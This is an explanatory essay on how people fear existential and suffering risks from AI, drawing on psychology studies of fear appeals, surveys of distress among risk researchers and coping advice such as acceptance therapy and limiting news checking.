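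| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Unable to have children | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – |
| Very long and good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The best evidence is the reminder, which more than doubled the share in both public samples. The version about children is weaker evidence because its effect in the American sample could have been due to chance.

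With 8 billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion, so anyone who simply counted deaths would agree with the majority's answer to the original question, that the first is greater. That answer therefore isn't a case of scope insensitivity. It needn't be a mistake either, because some moral views give little or no weight to people who would otherwise never exist. But since a few sentences changed so many answers, many people had probably not considered later generations at all.

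Participants judged how bad extinction would be, and nobody measured how afraid they were. Still, if people don't think of later generations when they judge extinction, they are unlikely to fear for them. Their fear would then respond only to the deaths of people now alive, and not to the loss of the future, which on some views accounts for most of the expected badness.

### What a strong or weak feeling tells us

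A frightened person often says that what she fears is likely, but she may not fully believe it. *Fighting against fear* (Elsey, 2020) describes three experiments in which people rated how likely feared events were and also made predictions or bets with money at stake. In two of them, women expected to walk barefoot up to a large spider and touch it with a brush. Participants who were very afraid rated the feared events much more likely than other participants did, but the two groups' bets differed far less consistently, even when the women were standing next to the spider. Among the fearful participants, those with stronger feelings tended to give higher ratings, but their ratings didn't correlate with their bets.

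Someone who feels certain that AI will kill her can ask what she would bet on. Nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on extinction, so she could instead consider a bet on something that should happen sooner if she is right, such as an AI system causing a disaster of a certain size within two years. If she wouldn't risk much money on it, her feeling is probably stronger than her belief.

The electric-shock experiment shows how people can fear a remote danger too much and a likelier one too little. When the outcome was almost certain, people would pay more to avoid losing $20 than to avoid the shock, so they seem to have thought the loss was worse. But when the chance was 1%, they would pay $7 to avoid the shock, seven times what they would pay to avoid the loss. Someone who paid exactly her expected loss would offer $7 only if she had a 35% chance of losing the $20.

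The same thing happened on a larger scale after the attacks of September 2001. Sunstein reports that many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is more dangerous. A hijacking was easy to picture and road accidents were too familiar to attract attention, so driving could feel safer.

Fear also fades faster than danger. Sunstein reports that people rush to buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake, then buy steadily less as their memories fade. Nobody remembers human extinction, so a lack of fear is very weak evidence that extinction is unlikely. A detailed story about a suffering risk can instead increase fear by making the outcome easier to picture, without making it more likely.

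Fear is a better guide when a danger is familiar and people have often seen how similar situations turn out, as when an experienced climber becomes uneasy about a loose hold. With existential and suffering risks, a strong feeling mostly means that someone has found a way to picture the outcome. People can better judge the size of these risks by writing down their probability estimates, along with how uncertain they are, and comparing them with their estimates for dangers they already live with.

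## Does fear make people act, and act well?

A person can estimate the risks and do nothing about them. Fear might get her to act, as it got the patient with a lump on her neck to see a doctor. People who work on existential risks disagree about whether fear helps them. Most experiments on how fear affects action have used health messages, and one person can do much more to reduce a health risk than an existential risk.

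### People who say that fear moved them

According to Kurth, anxiety about an uncertain threat prompts us to gather information and take care. A nurse uneasy about a dose checks the label again before giving it. A civil servant uneasy about an AI company's safety claims may ask to see the test results. If anxiety helps in this way, it should help most before a person has decided what to do.

Some people say that fear of AI led them to act as well as to look into the subject. One of them volunteers for PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development. For about a year from March 2023, this person grew more and more anxious about extinction, and gave money and helped online but avoided anything more public. One evening they broke down in tears and resolved to do whatever seemed most useful, however unpleasant. The volunteer then founded a local group alone, in Phoenix, Arizona, and began handing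 out flyers to strangers, expecting scorn. Almost all of the strangers were nice. The volunteer has since met several politicians, and reports that a state representative drafted a bill on AI transparency after a single meeting.

Another example is a reply to "Death with Dignity", a 2022 post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky was extremely pessimistic about humanity's chances of surviving AI. One reader wrote that the post, along with a research report whose strategy seemed unworkable, had shown that nobody knew what to do. This finally convinced the reader to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The reader planned to start by thinking about it for four days and expected it to remain a hobby.

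*A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* contains similar testimony. Its author, who writes books about existential risk, says fear about the future is the strongest motive for that work.

These accounts show that frightened people can act, but not how often fear leads people to act. People who give up after reading a frightening post are less likely to write about it than people who act, though one reader complained that Yudkowsky's post would make them neither happier nor more productive. Fear also wasn't the only possible motive. The volunteer believed that they weren't doing enough, and the reader had concluded that the experts had no plan. Either belief might have moved someone who felt no fear.

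### What frightening messages do in experiments

Psychologists have run many experiments on "fear appeals", messages that stress the harm people will suffer unless they do what the message recommends. For example, a leaflet might describe tetanus and urge readers to get vaccinated. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, which covered 248 samples and 27,372 people. On average, people who saw a frightening message moved 0.29 standard deviations further towards its recommendation, in their attitudes, intentions or behaviour, than those who saw a milder message or none.

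That is a modest effect. Suppose researchers score people's willingness to get vaccinated, and half of those who saw no frightening message score above 50. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of those who saw a frightening message would score above 50.

The effect varied with what the message said and what it asked people to do.

| Type of frightening message | Average effect | 95% range |
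|---|---|---|
| Says that the action works or that people can do it | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Says neither | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| Stresses how bad the harm is and the reader's own risk | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 |
| Stresses only how bad the harm is | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 |

These figures mostly come from comparing different studies, so vaccination messages may do better than exercise messages for some reason other than how often people have to act.

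The last row is relevant to suffering risks because people usually describe them by how bad they would be. When Tannenbaum and colleagues looked at behaviour alone, messages that stressed only how bad the harm would be had no clear effect (range −0.08 to 0.42), while messages that also stressed the reader's own risk did change behaviour (range 0.24 to 0.63). The ranges overlap, so the difference could be due to chance, but telling people how bad a catastrophe would be may change their views without affecting their behaviour.

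Making a message more frightening helped only up to a point. In 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. The average difference was −0.05, with a range of −0.34 to 0.24, so either a modest benefit or a modest harm is possible. A film or leaflet is unlikely to cause terror, but these results give no reason to think that more fear would have produced more action.

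A newer analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), combined 158 comparisons with 19,736 people and found an average effect of 0.31. Messages that said the recommended action works had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that didn't. Telling people that they were able to take that action made no clear difference. But only one experiment in the collection had varied the two kinds of reassurance separately, so it is too early to conclude that the second kind is useless.

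Both analyses tested frightening messages rather than fear itself. Only 71 of the 248 samples in the earlier one included a measure of fear. In those samples, the messages raised fear by one standard deviation. Across all 248, the messages had a far smaller effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues add that such messages may also cause anger or disgust, which could explain part or all of the messages' effect.

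Behaviour is also harder to change than intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, only one of which measured what people did. In that study, people were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccination after seeing a flipchart with a fear appeal than after seeing one without.

### Tackling the danger or tackling the fear

The extended parallel process model, summarised in *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, is the best-known explanation of why frightening messages sometimes fail. Suppose a smoker reads that smoking may kill her. According to the model, she judges how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems serious, she becomes afraid and considers what she can do about it.

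If she believes that quitting would protect her and that she can quit, she tries to reduce the danger, perhaps by looking for a clinic. In the model, this is "danger control". If she thinks it is too late, or that she would fail, she is still frightened but sees no way to become safer, so she tries to reduce the fear instead by avoiding the subject, playing down the threat or rejecting the message. This is "fear control", and it can make her feel better while leaving her in just as much danger.

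Psychologists had described such reactions by 1953. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts Janis and Feshbach's finding that year that people may stop paying attention to an alarming topic, turn against whoever raised it, or forget or deny what they heard. A man who reads that AI could kill everyone and dismisses the writer as a crank may be protecting himself from fear. He may also have a good reason, and we can't tell from the dismissal alone.

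The evidence partly supports the model. In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), Witte and Allen found that people changed their behaviour most after strong fear appeals combined with messages that encouraged a high sense of efficacy. They also found that frightening messages caused both protective action and defensive avoidance. Peters and colleagues later found only six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In these experiments, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

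Tannenbaum and colleagues, however, found that frightening messages had a positive average effect even when they didn't mention efficacy, and they identified no circumstances in which such messages backfire. One explanation is that people relied on what they already believed they could do, which may be enough for familiar health risks. Smokers, for example, don't need a leaflet to tell them that quitting is good for them.

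Messages that discourage people may be the more relevant comparison for existential risk. Bigsby and Albarracín found that messages describing the recommended action as difficult had an average effect of only 0.09 (range −0.05 to 0.23). This estimate comes from just ten comparisons, and the effect was not clearly different, in a statistical test, from that of messages that didn't mention difficulty.

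They also cite a 2014 analysis by Sheeran and colleagues, who looked at whether people's beliefs had changed. Interventions that raised people's confidence in the action and in themselves did better than those that raised neither, by 0.98 standard deviations across seven comparisons. This suggests that raising confidence matters more than including an encouraging sentence, which people may not believe.

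### Dangers that one person can barely reduce

A smoker who quits makes herself safer, but almost nobody can make themselves much safer from human extinction. Suppose a year of volunteering would cut the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, that would save eight lives in expectation, which is a great deal for one year's work. But the volunteer's own chance of dying would fall by only one in a billion, too little for her to notice.

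Someone who is afraid mainly for herself may reasonably conclude that nothing she does will help, and so try to reduce her fear instead. She has more reason to act if she thinks about everyone, or about what she could achieve as part of a large group. Health messages seldom require people to think this way. They also tend to recommend something doctors agree on, such as a vaccination, whereas people who worry about AI disagree about whether to do technical research or campaign for a pause.

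Climate change is a closer comparison, since one person can do little about it alone, but the two large analyses grouped environmental messages with messages about other social concerns. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24 in 13 samples (range 0.02 to 0.45). Bigsby and Albarracín found only 0.06 in 11 comparisons, against 0.55 for messages about cancer. On the earlier vaccination scale, an effect of 0.06 would raise the share of people scoring above 50 from 50% to about 52%.

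These experiments suggest that frightening messages about shared dangers have a positive but possibly tiny effect. Four in five comparisons in the newer analysis concerned health, and neither analysis had a separate category for threats to human survival. Applying the overall average of about 0.3 to a message about AI would be a mistake.

Other studies have only measured correlations between fear and action. *What motivates people to defend science*, a study of people on the mailing list for the 2017 March for Science, describes mixed results from earlier studies. In one, people who were more afraid tended to participate less in political campaigns but do more of some other activities, such as talking to people about voting. In another, about climate action, moderates and liberals who believed that action would work tended to be less afraid, as the model would lead us to expect, but conservatives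 who believed this tended to be more afraid.

Even a strong correlation between fear and action wouldn't show that fear causes action, because working on a danger can also make people afraid of it. One LessWrong user lost an intense fear of AI by turning to other things for a few years, but the fear came back when they decided to do something about the problem. A survey taken at that point would have recorded someone who was both afraid and taking action, even though the decision to act had revived the fear.

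Steven Pinker argues that talk of doom makes people give up. His evidence is a correlation from a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that the future looks so grim that we should focus on looking after ourselves and those we love. But people can agree with that and still vote for a climate treaty. We also can't tell from the survey how many of them would have agreed if they had never heard a warning. The *Detailed Critique* replies that worry may be what gets people to fly less or donate to research on the risks. That is possible too, but the paper's only positive evidence is its author's own experience.

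### An alarm for short bursts

In June 2026, podcast host Luisa Rodriguez (2026) asked her guest Spencer Greenberg, founder of ClearerThinking.org, how much anxiety would be right if worry were proportional to the size of existential risks. He replied that constant vigilance prepares people for drastic action but is a bad state to stay in because it wears out the body and mind.

Greenberg compared people working on these risks to Olympic athletes. Even an athlete who cares only about winning doesn't push her body to its limit every day, because she would perform worse. He described a pattern of boom and bust, in which someone becomes frightened, works extremely hard, burns out and has to stop. He thinks this is a poor strategy even when judged only by how much good the person does.

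The comparison is a good argument for rest but a weaker one against fear, because an athlete can rest on Sunday and still be nervous before every race. Greenberg also conceded that the guilt and self-criticism that drive many high achievers often improve their performance, though he said this greatly harms them psychologically. He called these motives "dirty fuel", a phrase he borrowed from Stephen Zerfas. He didn't cite an experiment comparing frightened and calm people over months of work.

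Some of the evidence on frightening messages fits his view. The messages had twice as large an effect on single acts as on repeated ones, as we would expect if fear mostly motivates people briefly. But the effect on repeated acts was still positive. The effect of the messages also doesn't seem to vanish quickly, since it wasn't clearly smaller in studies that measured the outcome after more than two weeks than in studies that measured it the same day. Two weeks is short, though, compared with a career in alignment research or biosecurity.

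The PauseAI volunteer's story also fits. The decision to found the group followed a crisis one evening. The volunteer says they no longer feel anxious about the end of the world, only about things like preparing presentations. Fear may have helped to start the work, but it wasn't needed to keep the work going.

Greenberg's claim is therefore a stronger objection to permanent alarm than to a disposition to feel fear. Someone who feels acute fear a few times a year and otherwise works normally isn't in the state he criticises. Rodriguez still felt drawn to the idea that intense fear was "proportionate to the truth". But when Greenberg asked where she would set her fear if she had a dial for it, she said she would turn it a long way down, though not to zero.

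### Fear and good decisions

Fear can also make people do the wrong thing, as when some Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 2001. Someone very frightened of AI might likewise back the first plan she hears without asking whether it would work.

eLife's *Inflexible anxieties* describes research by Mahajan and colleagues into when we should let fear guide our choices. They distinguish a system that learns from the results of our actions and a "Pavlovian" fear system that makes us pull back automatically from anything we associate with danger. Pulling back keeps us safe, but it can cost us food, money or whatever else we might have gained.

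In computer simulations, Mahajan and colleagues compared agents whose fear had a fixed influence with agents whose fear lost influence as their surroundings became more predictable. The second kind balanced safety and reward better. Someone who has never seen a jellyfish is wise to avoid them all, but once she has learned which ones sting, she gains no safety by avoiding the rest.

The researchers then put people in a virtual reality game, where they had to approach or withdraw from things that might give them a mild electric shock. A model in which fear's influence fell as uncertainty fell best explained people's choices and reaction times. This suggests that healthy fear is flexible, and that people with anxiety disorders may have trouble turning it down when a situation becomes predictable.

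The experiment doesn't quite show that people should grow calmer as they learn more about existential risks, because participants could find out what was dangerous by trying things and sometimes getting a shock, and nobody can learn about extinction that way. If uncertainty about AI remains high, Mahajan and colleagues' model might even imply that fear should keep its influence.

But the fear in this model only makes a person withdraw, so whether it leads to a good decision depends on whether withdrawing would help. It could be the right choice for an executive deciding whether to release an AI system that her staff don't understand. A member of the public can't withdraw from the danger, only from news about it, which makes him no safer.

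Someone designing a test for dangerous AI behaviour has to notice small errors and consider explanations she doesn't like, and pulling back would help with neither. Moderate anxiety might still make her more careful, as Kurth would expect. In the noise experiment, anxious students matched their choices to the danger slightly better than calm ones did. But the students spent a few seconds on each choice, so the result doesn't show how anxiety would affect a year of research.

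*Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests that people who avoid looking at their own fear may turn plausible concerns into existential ones, and may come to care more about the problem being existential than about solving it. It accepts that warnings about AI contain sound logic and a real concern, but suggests that the desperate tone of some of them comes from elsewhere. This is one person's impression of a community, and we would also expect people who had examined the evidence carefully and found it alarming to sound desperate. The possibility gives frightened people grounds to check their reasoning, but it doesn't justify others in ignoring them.

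### Giving people something to do

Yudkowsky's 2022 posts led to a dispute about whether pessimists should soften their message. Haggstrom (2024) writes that too much optimism could lead decision-makers to press ahead recklessly with unsafe technology, while too much pessimism could lead researchers, politicians and the public to give up. He notes that extra caution is less obviously catastrophic than recklessness.

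The people in these two cases have very different amounts of control. An executive who reads a frightening message can reduce the danger with a single decision to postpone a release, while a student who reads the same message may see no way to reduce it.

A user called tcelferact visited the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do as much good as possible, less often because posts with titles such as "We're All Gonna Die" were so hard to read. The user asked writers to consider what action they want readers to take, and to make sure they have a good answer. Yudkowsky's letter to *Time* magazine was harrowing, but it met this standard because it called on readers to support particular policies.

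The experiments give this advice some support, since messages that said the recommended action works had about twice the effect of those that didn't. *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood* similarly argues that people already tired of hearing about crises will take a new one seriously only if they find it plausible and enormous but also believe it isn't inevitable.

Two people replied to tcelferact that truth should come before readers' feelings when the two conflict. tcelferact had already said that nobody should censor a realistic assessment, and rejected a proposal to let users filter out pessimistic posts about AI, because users might miss important information. But a writer who believes the danger is great may not know what would reduce it. If she adds a recommendation just to keep readers from despairing, she may send them to work on something useless. She would do better to say she doesn't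 know, and perhaps ask them to help find out.

### Anger

In the same discussion, Geoffrey Miller argued that people who worry about existential risks try too hard to avoid anger. He thinks despair and general anxiety make people wait passively for disaster, while moral outrage leads them to rally others. He also thinks outrage is an appropriate response if AI companies are imposing outrageous risks on everyone.

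One advantage of anger over fear is that it directs attention to someone who could behave differently. People angry with a company can petition it, picket it or ask their representatives to regulate it. Anger therefore suits some risks better than others. Nobody is to blame for an asteroid, and if vast suffering arose as a side effect of what billions of people did, it would be hard to say whom to be angry with.

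Miller himself acknowledged that outrage divides people into friends and enemies, can motivate violence and makes objective analysis harder. These are serious drawbacks in a field where campaigners may need the cooperation of engineers at the companies they criticise, and where the facts are so uncertain. He believed that people could combine outrage with high standards of evidence, but he didn't say how. tcelferact didn't object to outrage as long as writers also described what they were doing and what they wanted readers to do.

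No experiment here settles whether anger works better than fear. The fear-appeal studies can't settle it because some of their messages may have worked by making people angry.

### Hope and determination

Greenberg recommended a modest kind of hope. He said that anyone certain that humanity is doomed is overconfident, and that people without that certainty still have something to work for. Rodriguez described a way to put this into practice. She accepts that there may be no problem, or nothing anyone can do, and concentrates on the possibility that people's efforts will make the difference.

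Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that things will go well whatever anyone does, a 30% chance that they will go badly whatever anyone does, and a 20% chance that the result depends on what people do. Their work can matter only in the last case, so it makes sense to choose whatever would help most there. But they should remember that that case is only 20% likely when they compare this work with, say, preventing malaria, where they can be much surer of helping.

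She would also be mistaken if acting as though the problem can be solved led her to believe that it is easy. According to one commenter, Yudkowsky's 2022 post warned against a similar habit of adopting optimistic assumptions because the pessimistic ones seem to leave people with nothing to do. An engineer might then spend years on a safety method that works only if AI develops slowly, without good evidence that it would.

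People can stay determined without thinking the odds are good. The PauseAI volunteer thinks it more likely than not that everyone will die soon, yet continues to organise, and calls this "playing to my outs". In card games, a player's outs are the cards that could still save a losing hand. The player may have only a small chance of drawing one, but if she is certain to lose without it, she should play as if it will come.

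## What does lasting fear of these risks do to people, and what eases it?

The PauseAI volunteer expects to lose and no longer feels anxious about the end of the world. Other people who work on existential risks find the risks much harder to live with, though they complain more often of exhaustion and guilt than of terror.

### A survey of people who do this work

In 2026, Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and other large problems. Greenberg discussed the results on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on such problems. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

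Clearer Thinking, Greenberg's organisation, posted an open invitation on the Effective Altruism Forum to what appears to be the same survey. It asked anyone who worked or had worked on these problems to answer anonymously, and told readers that the questions were about psychological challenges.

*Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026) lists the problems reported by a sample of about 80 people.

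| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (secretly fearing that one isn't good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Difficulties in relationships | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

The median respondent chose six problems from the survey's list. About 52% said their difficulties hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Yet Greenberg said very few seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression.

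Even if his team had picked 80 people at random, chance alone could have moved the 52% by about 11 percentage points either way. A bigger problem is that people chose whether to answer. Suppose 1,000 people saw the invitation and 300 of them were struggling. If 15% of those 300 answered but only 5% of the others did, the survey would include 45 struggling people and 35 others, a rate of 56% when the true rate was 30%. The bias could also run the other way, if the most exhausted people had no energy for surveys. So the survey shows that these difficulties exist, but not how common they are in the field.

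We also can't tell how much of the strain comes from thinking about catastrophe. Fear of death, which could mean fear for oneself or for others, came last on the list, and only about 9% mentioned it when they described their difficulties in their own words. Long hours, short contracts and competition for jobs may explain a lot of the strain. In 2020, the journal Nature surveyed about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, most of whom weren't working on existential risks, and 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns.

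The stakes can still make ordinary strain worse. One respondent wrote that because the world's need is effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". Therapists who treat people in this field told Rodriguez about patients who feel a constant, low-grade sense of emergency, check the news compulsively and feel they can't slow down.

Other respondents said their anxiety fell once they started the work. A couple complained that the survey let them report only how much the work had harmed their mental health, not that it had helped.

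### Distress about AI among everyone else

Concern about AI is common and growing. In a Pew Research Center survey of more than 3,400 American adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021 (Infobae, *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial*, 2026). Among people aged 18 to 29, the share rose from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026 (CBS News, *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?*, 2026).

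But someone can be more concerned than excited about AI without being distressed. Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford University's AI Index, said that most distress about AI has more immediate causes than extinction, such as the fear of losing a job. AI researchers seem to have similar priorities. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of those surveyed named existential risk as their greatest worry.

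There is less evidence from clinics, and most of it is therapists' accounts of their own clients. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي* describes a workshop in Oregon where the therapist Rachel Wood asked colleagues whether clients brought up existential worries about AI. About half said yes. Each of them may have had only one such client, and therapists with such clients may be more likely to attend a workshop on AI.

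Many of these clients may not be ill. Blashki (2026), in *‘I think I have AI anxiety’*, describes a patient who was persistently uneasy about AI but had no panic attacks or clinical anxiety. A psychiatric review, *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, treats fear for humanity's survival as one of five kinds of anxiety about AI. It suggests that this fear may be stronger in people who tolerate uncertainty badly or tend to interpret uncertain events as catastrophes, and notes that warnings from prominent experts can strengthen it. A person frightened by these warnings may not be misinterpreting anything, because some experts do expect a catastrophe.

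Researchers know more about distress over climate change. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. In a later American survey of more than 15,000 people of the same ages, 38% said the same. These are self-reports rather than diagnoses, but a question about daily life is much more informative than one about concern. Nobody seems to have asked a sample of this size whether their feelings about human extinction harm their daily lives.

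The sociologist Sherry Turkle sees a parallel between the two. She says in The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* that people feel something is deeply wrong, but acting may seem futile, so their depression becomes diffuse.

### Fear of extinction and fear of suffering

Surveys hardly distinguish fear of extinction from fear of suffering risks, but first-person accounts suggest that the two can feel quite different.

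One mother who works on global problems wrote that she thinks extinction is bad because an immense future would be lost, but that her feelings are mostly about her son, who might not reach adulthood. A friend of hers compared living with the risk to crossing a very high glass bridge. Most of the time he looks ahead and everything seems normal, but when he looks down, the vertigo is overwhelming. Another friend was depressed for a couple of months after AI advanced faster than expected. A third found it hard to make decisions about having children because she could no longer picture their lives.

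*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), by another parent, compares the feeling to having a terminally ill loved one, except that everyone has the illness. The parent also grieves for the future they had hoped for, in which technology would let people live for thousands of years.

One person posted about their fear of suffering risks, which had preoccupied them for more than a month. With other dangers, they could find something acceptable even in the worst case, but not with these, so a low probability brought little relief. People replied with several reasons to think the feared outcome was very unlikely. The writer thanked them and said this helped, then asked one of them about another scenario.

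In these accounts, fear of extinction resembles grief in that it concerns particular people and comes and goes. Fear of suffering risks looks more like an obsession with something that might happen to the writer, although most victims would probably be other people. The mother hadn't looked into suffering risks at all, because she couldn't bear the thought of her son suffering.

These accounts come from a few people who chose to write about their feelings, so we can't tell from them what most frightened people go through. Someone else might be obsessed with extinction, or feel a quiet sadness about animals and digital minds.

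### Why weighing the evidence may not help

In cognitive behavioural therapy, a common treatment for anxiety, a therapist often asks the patient to weigh the evidence for a frightening thought. In Greenberg's example, someone worries because a friend hasn't replied to a message. She may be assuming the friend no longer likes her. Once she lists the evidence on both sides, she'll probably notice that the friend is often slow to reply, and feel better.

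The exercise works by correcting an exaggerated belief. If a researcher has spent two years reading about AI and puts the chance of extinction at 10%, listing the evidence again will probably lead her to the same estimate and leave her just as frightened. Greenberg thinks it's unhelpful for a friend or therapist to suggest the exercise to someone who has already thought hard about the risks.

Working out what they expect can help people who have never done it properly. *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, which appeared on LessWrong in 2022 after Yudkowsky's very pessimistic post, advised readers to do this before reacting to other people's alarm. One reader replied that this was the hard part, because he couldn't tell whether the people who said he was going to die were right, even though he had followed the subject for years and could explain some of the technical problems. Another commenter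 pointed out that Yudkowsky was an outlier even among specialists who took the danger seriously. Readers who can't judge the arguments can at least find out how widely the experts disagree.

Weighing the evidence can also help someone whose fear is stronger than her belief in the danger, like the women in the spider experiments whose bets showed less fear than their ratings did. But if she has to repeat the exercise every evening, it has probably become part of the worrying. She may do better to examine other beliefs that keep her frightened, such as the belief that she'll miss something vital if she doesn't read the news, which she can test by not reading it for a week.

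### Acceptance

Someone who has good reason to believe in a danger can try to change how she responds to the belief rather than the belief itself. Greenberg recommends acceptance, by which he means she stops fighting the fact that the outcome is possible. She doesn't have to be content with the outcome or stop trying to prevent it.

He imagines a patient who will probably die within a year but could improve her chances through treatment. If she tells herself she'll certainly be fine, she may neglect the treatment, and she'll have to keep pushing away the thought of death. If she accepts that she may die, she can spend that effort on the treatment.

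Greenberg thinks this works partly because we judge our situation against what we expected. A woman who had $10,000 and loses $3,000 to a scam is miserable whenever she sees $7,000 in her account. If she had started with $4,000 and received $3,000, the same balance would delight her. Someone who had always assumed that humanity was safe may feel robbed by a 10% risk until she gets used to it. Nate Soares gives the related advice to face the outcome one fears, because someone who has accepted that it could happen no longer has to flinch whenever it comes to mind.

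The *Slow Guide* instead recommends accepting only one's feelings, not the state of the world, which it wants to change. It says that people can tolerate almost any emotion, and that struggling against one makes it worse. Someone who feels dread at dinner can let it be there and still enjoy the food and the company. In its author's experience, dread is more likely to fade when it isn't fought. People who are less desperate to get rid of a feeling can also pause before acting on it and ask whether the action would do any good.

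The guide says its approach draws on acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for unpleasant thoughts and feelings while acting on what matters to them. In 2015, Jacqueline A-Tjak and colleagues combined 39 randomised trials of this therapy, with 1,821 patients. Treated patients did better than control groups by 0.57 standard deviations. If the results follow a bell curve, about 72% of treated patients did better than the average control patient. The advantage was larger over people on a waiting list (0.82) than over people who received an inactive treatment (0.51), so part of the benefit may come from getting attention and expecting to improve. The therapy was not clearly better than established treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy.

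The patients had problems such as anxiety disorders, depression, addiction and chronic pain. They weren't seeking help with fear of extinction, so we don't know whether the therapy would work as well for that. But the therapy doesn't require patients to believe the danger isn't real, so it is promising for someone who has considered the evidence and still thinks the risk is serious.

### Looking at the danger without staring

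Both guides put truth before comfort. The *Quick Guide* tells readers to find their own way of living with the risk, as long as it keeps them in touch with reality. The *Slow Guide* rules out comfort from false beliefs or from distractions that let people live as if the danger didn't exist. Its author thinks most people look at the danger far too little, and would rather look at it too much than too little.

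That could be bad advice for a reader who already thinks about little else. The mother with the young son fears she would break if she stared too hard at the possibility of losing him. She compares that possibility to the sun, whose brightness people can measure with instruments without going blind. Similarly, someone can keep an honest estimate of the risk and act on it without trying to feel how terrible the outcome would be. The *Slow Guide*'s objection would apply only if she thought about the danger so little that she stopped acting on it.

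Putting truth first also rules out too much gloom. The *Slow Guide* describes its author's temptation to raise their own estimate of doom, because certainty can be easier to bear than doubt and because further bad news hurts less when a person has no hope left. It adds that depressed people make gloomier predictions about everything. People who become sure of catastrophe during a bad month should therefore recheck their estimate when they feel better.

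### Keeping up an ordinary life

Someone who expects the world to end soon may see little point in saving money, spending time with friends or making plans. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a normal life is worth living even for people who, like him, think catastrophe is very likely.

One of Mowshowitz's reasons is that a normal future could still happen. Suppose a woman of 30 thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone within 20 years, and so spends everything she earns. By her own estimate, she has an even chance of being 50 with no savings. He thinks living as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a week or a month but soon feels empty. She would also have a new worry, knowing that she wasn't ready for a future that might well arrive.

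He recalls that RAND Corporation employees who planned American nuclear strategy didn't pay into their retirement accounts, because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. He thinks this may not have been crazy, given what they knew. But the nuclear war they expected never came, and they would have needed the money.

Mowshowitz also thinks that people who drop ordinary life lose touch with those around them and find it hard to admit a mistake. He advises people to keep saving, to avoid large debts other than a mortgage, and to have children if they would otherwise want them. This is one man's opinion, and it is more persuasive about savings than about children, because the mother's account shows that a parent's fear can center on their child. She also wrote that when the fear gets too strong, she remembers how happy her son is and how good it is that he has been alive at all.

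Friends and relatives can help even if they think the risks are nonsense. Greenberg advises against trying to convince them. Someone who works on these risks can say that she finds her work disturbing and hard to stop thinking about, and most people who care about her will sympathise. If she argues about AI, they will probably argue back, and she may end up feeling lonelier.

Depression can make people withdraw from all of this. Greenberg describes a treatment called behavioural activation, in which depressed people list things they used to enjoy, predict how much they'll enjoy each one, do it and rate it afterwards. They usually enjoy the activities more than they expected. They can do this without first settling whether life has meaning or humanity will survive.

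### News and checking

Following every development in AI often fails to reduce fear of its dangers, even though facing a fear usually weakens it. Greenberg explains why with the example of a friend who flies regularly but is still terrified of flying. The friend checks the weather repeatedly before each flight and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he learns only that flying is safe if he keeps checking.

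Someone who reads AI news all evening may similarly credit her vigilance each time a night passes without disaster. Unlike the friend, she fears something that may be dangerous, but her reading doesn't reduce the danger. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time, a frightening article only reminds people of a danger they already knew about.

He reads one news story a day, chosen by a service he subscribes to. People who need to follow AI for their work can pick a few reliable sources and check them at set times, so they can stop watching in between without worrying about missing something. He also suggests replacing scrolling with something that meets the same need. If a person scrolls because she is tired, for instance, she needs a walk or a call with a friend, not more work.

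The therapists Jenny and Justin Matthews gave CBS News similar advice. They see nothing wrong with reading about AI out of curiosity, but tell people not to start reading out of worry.

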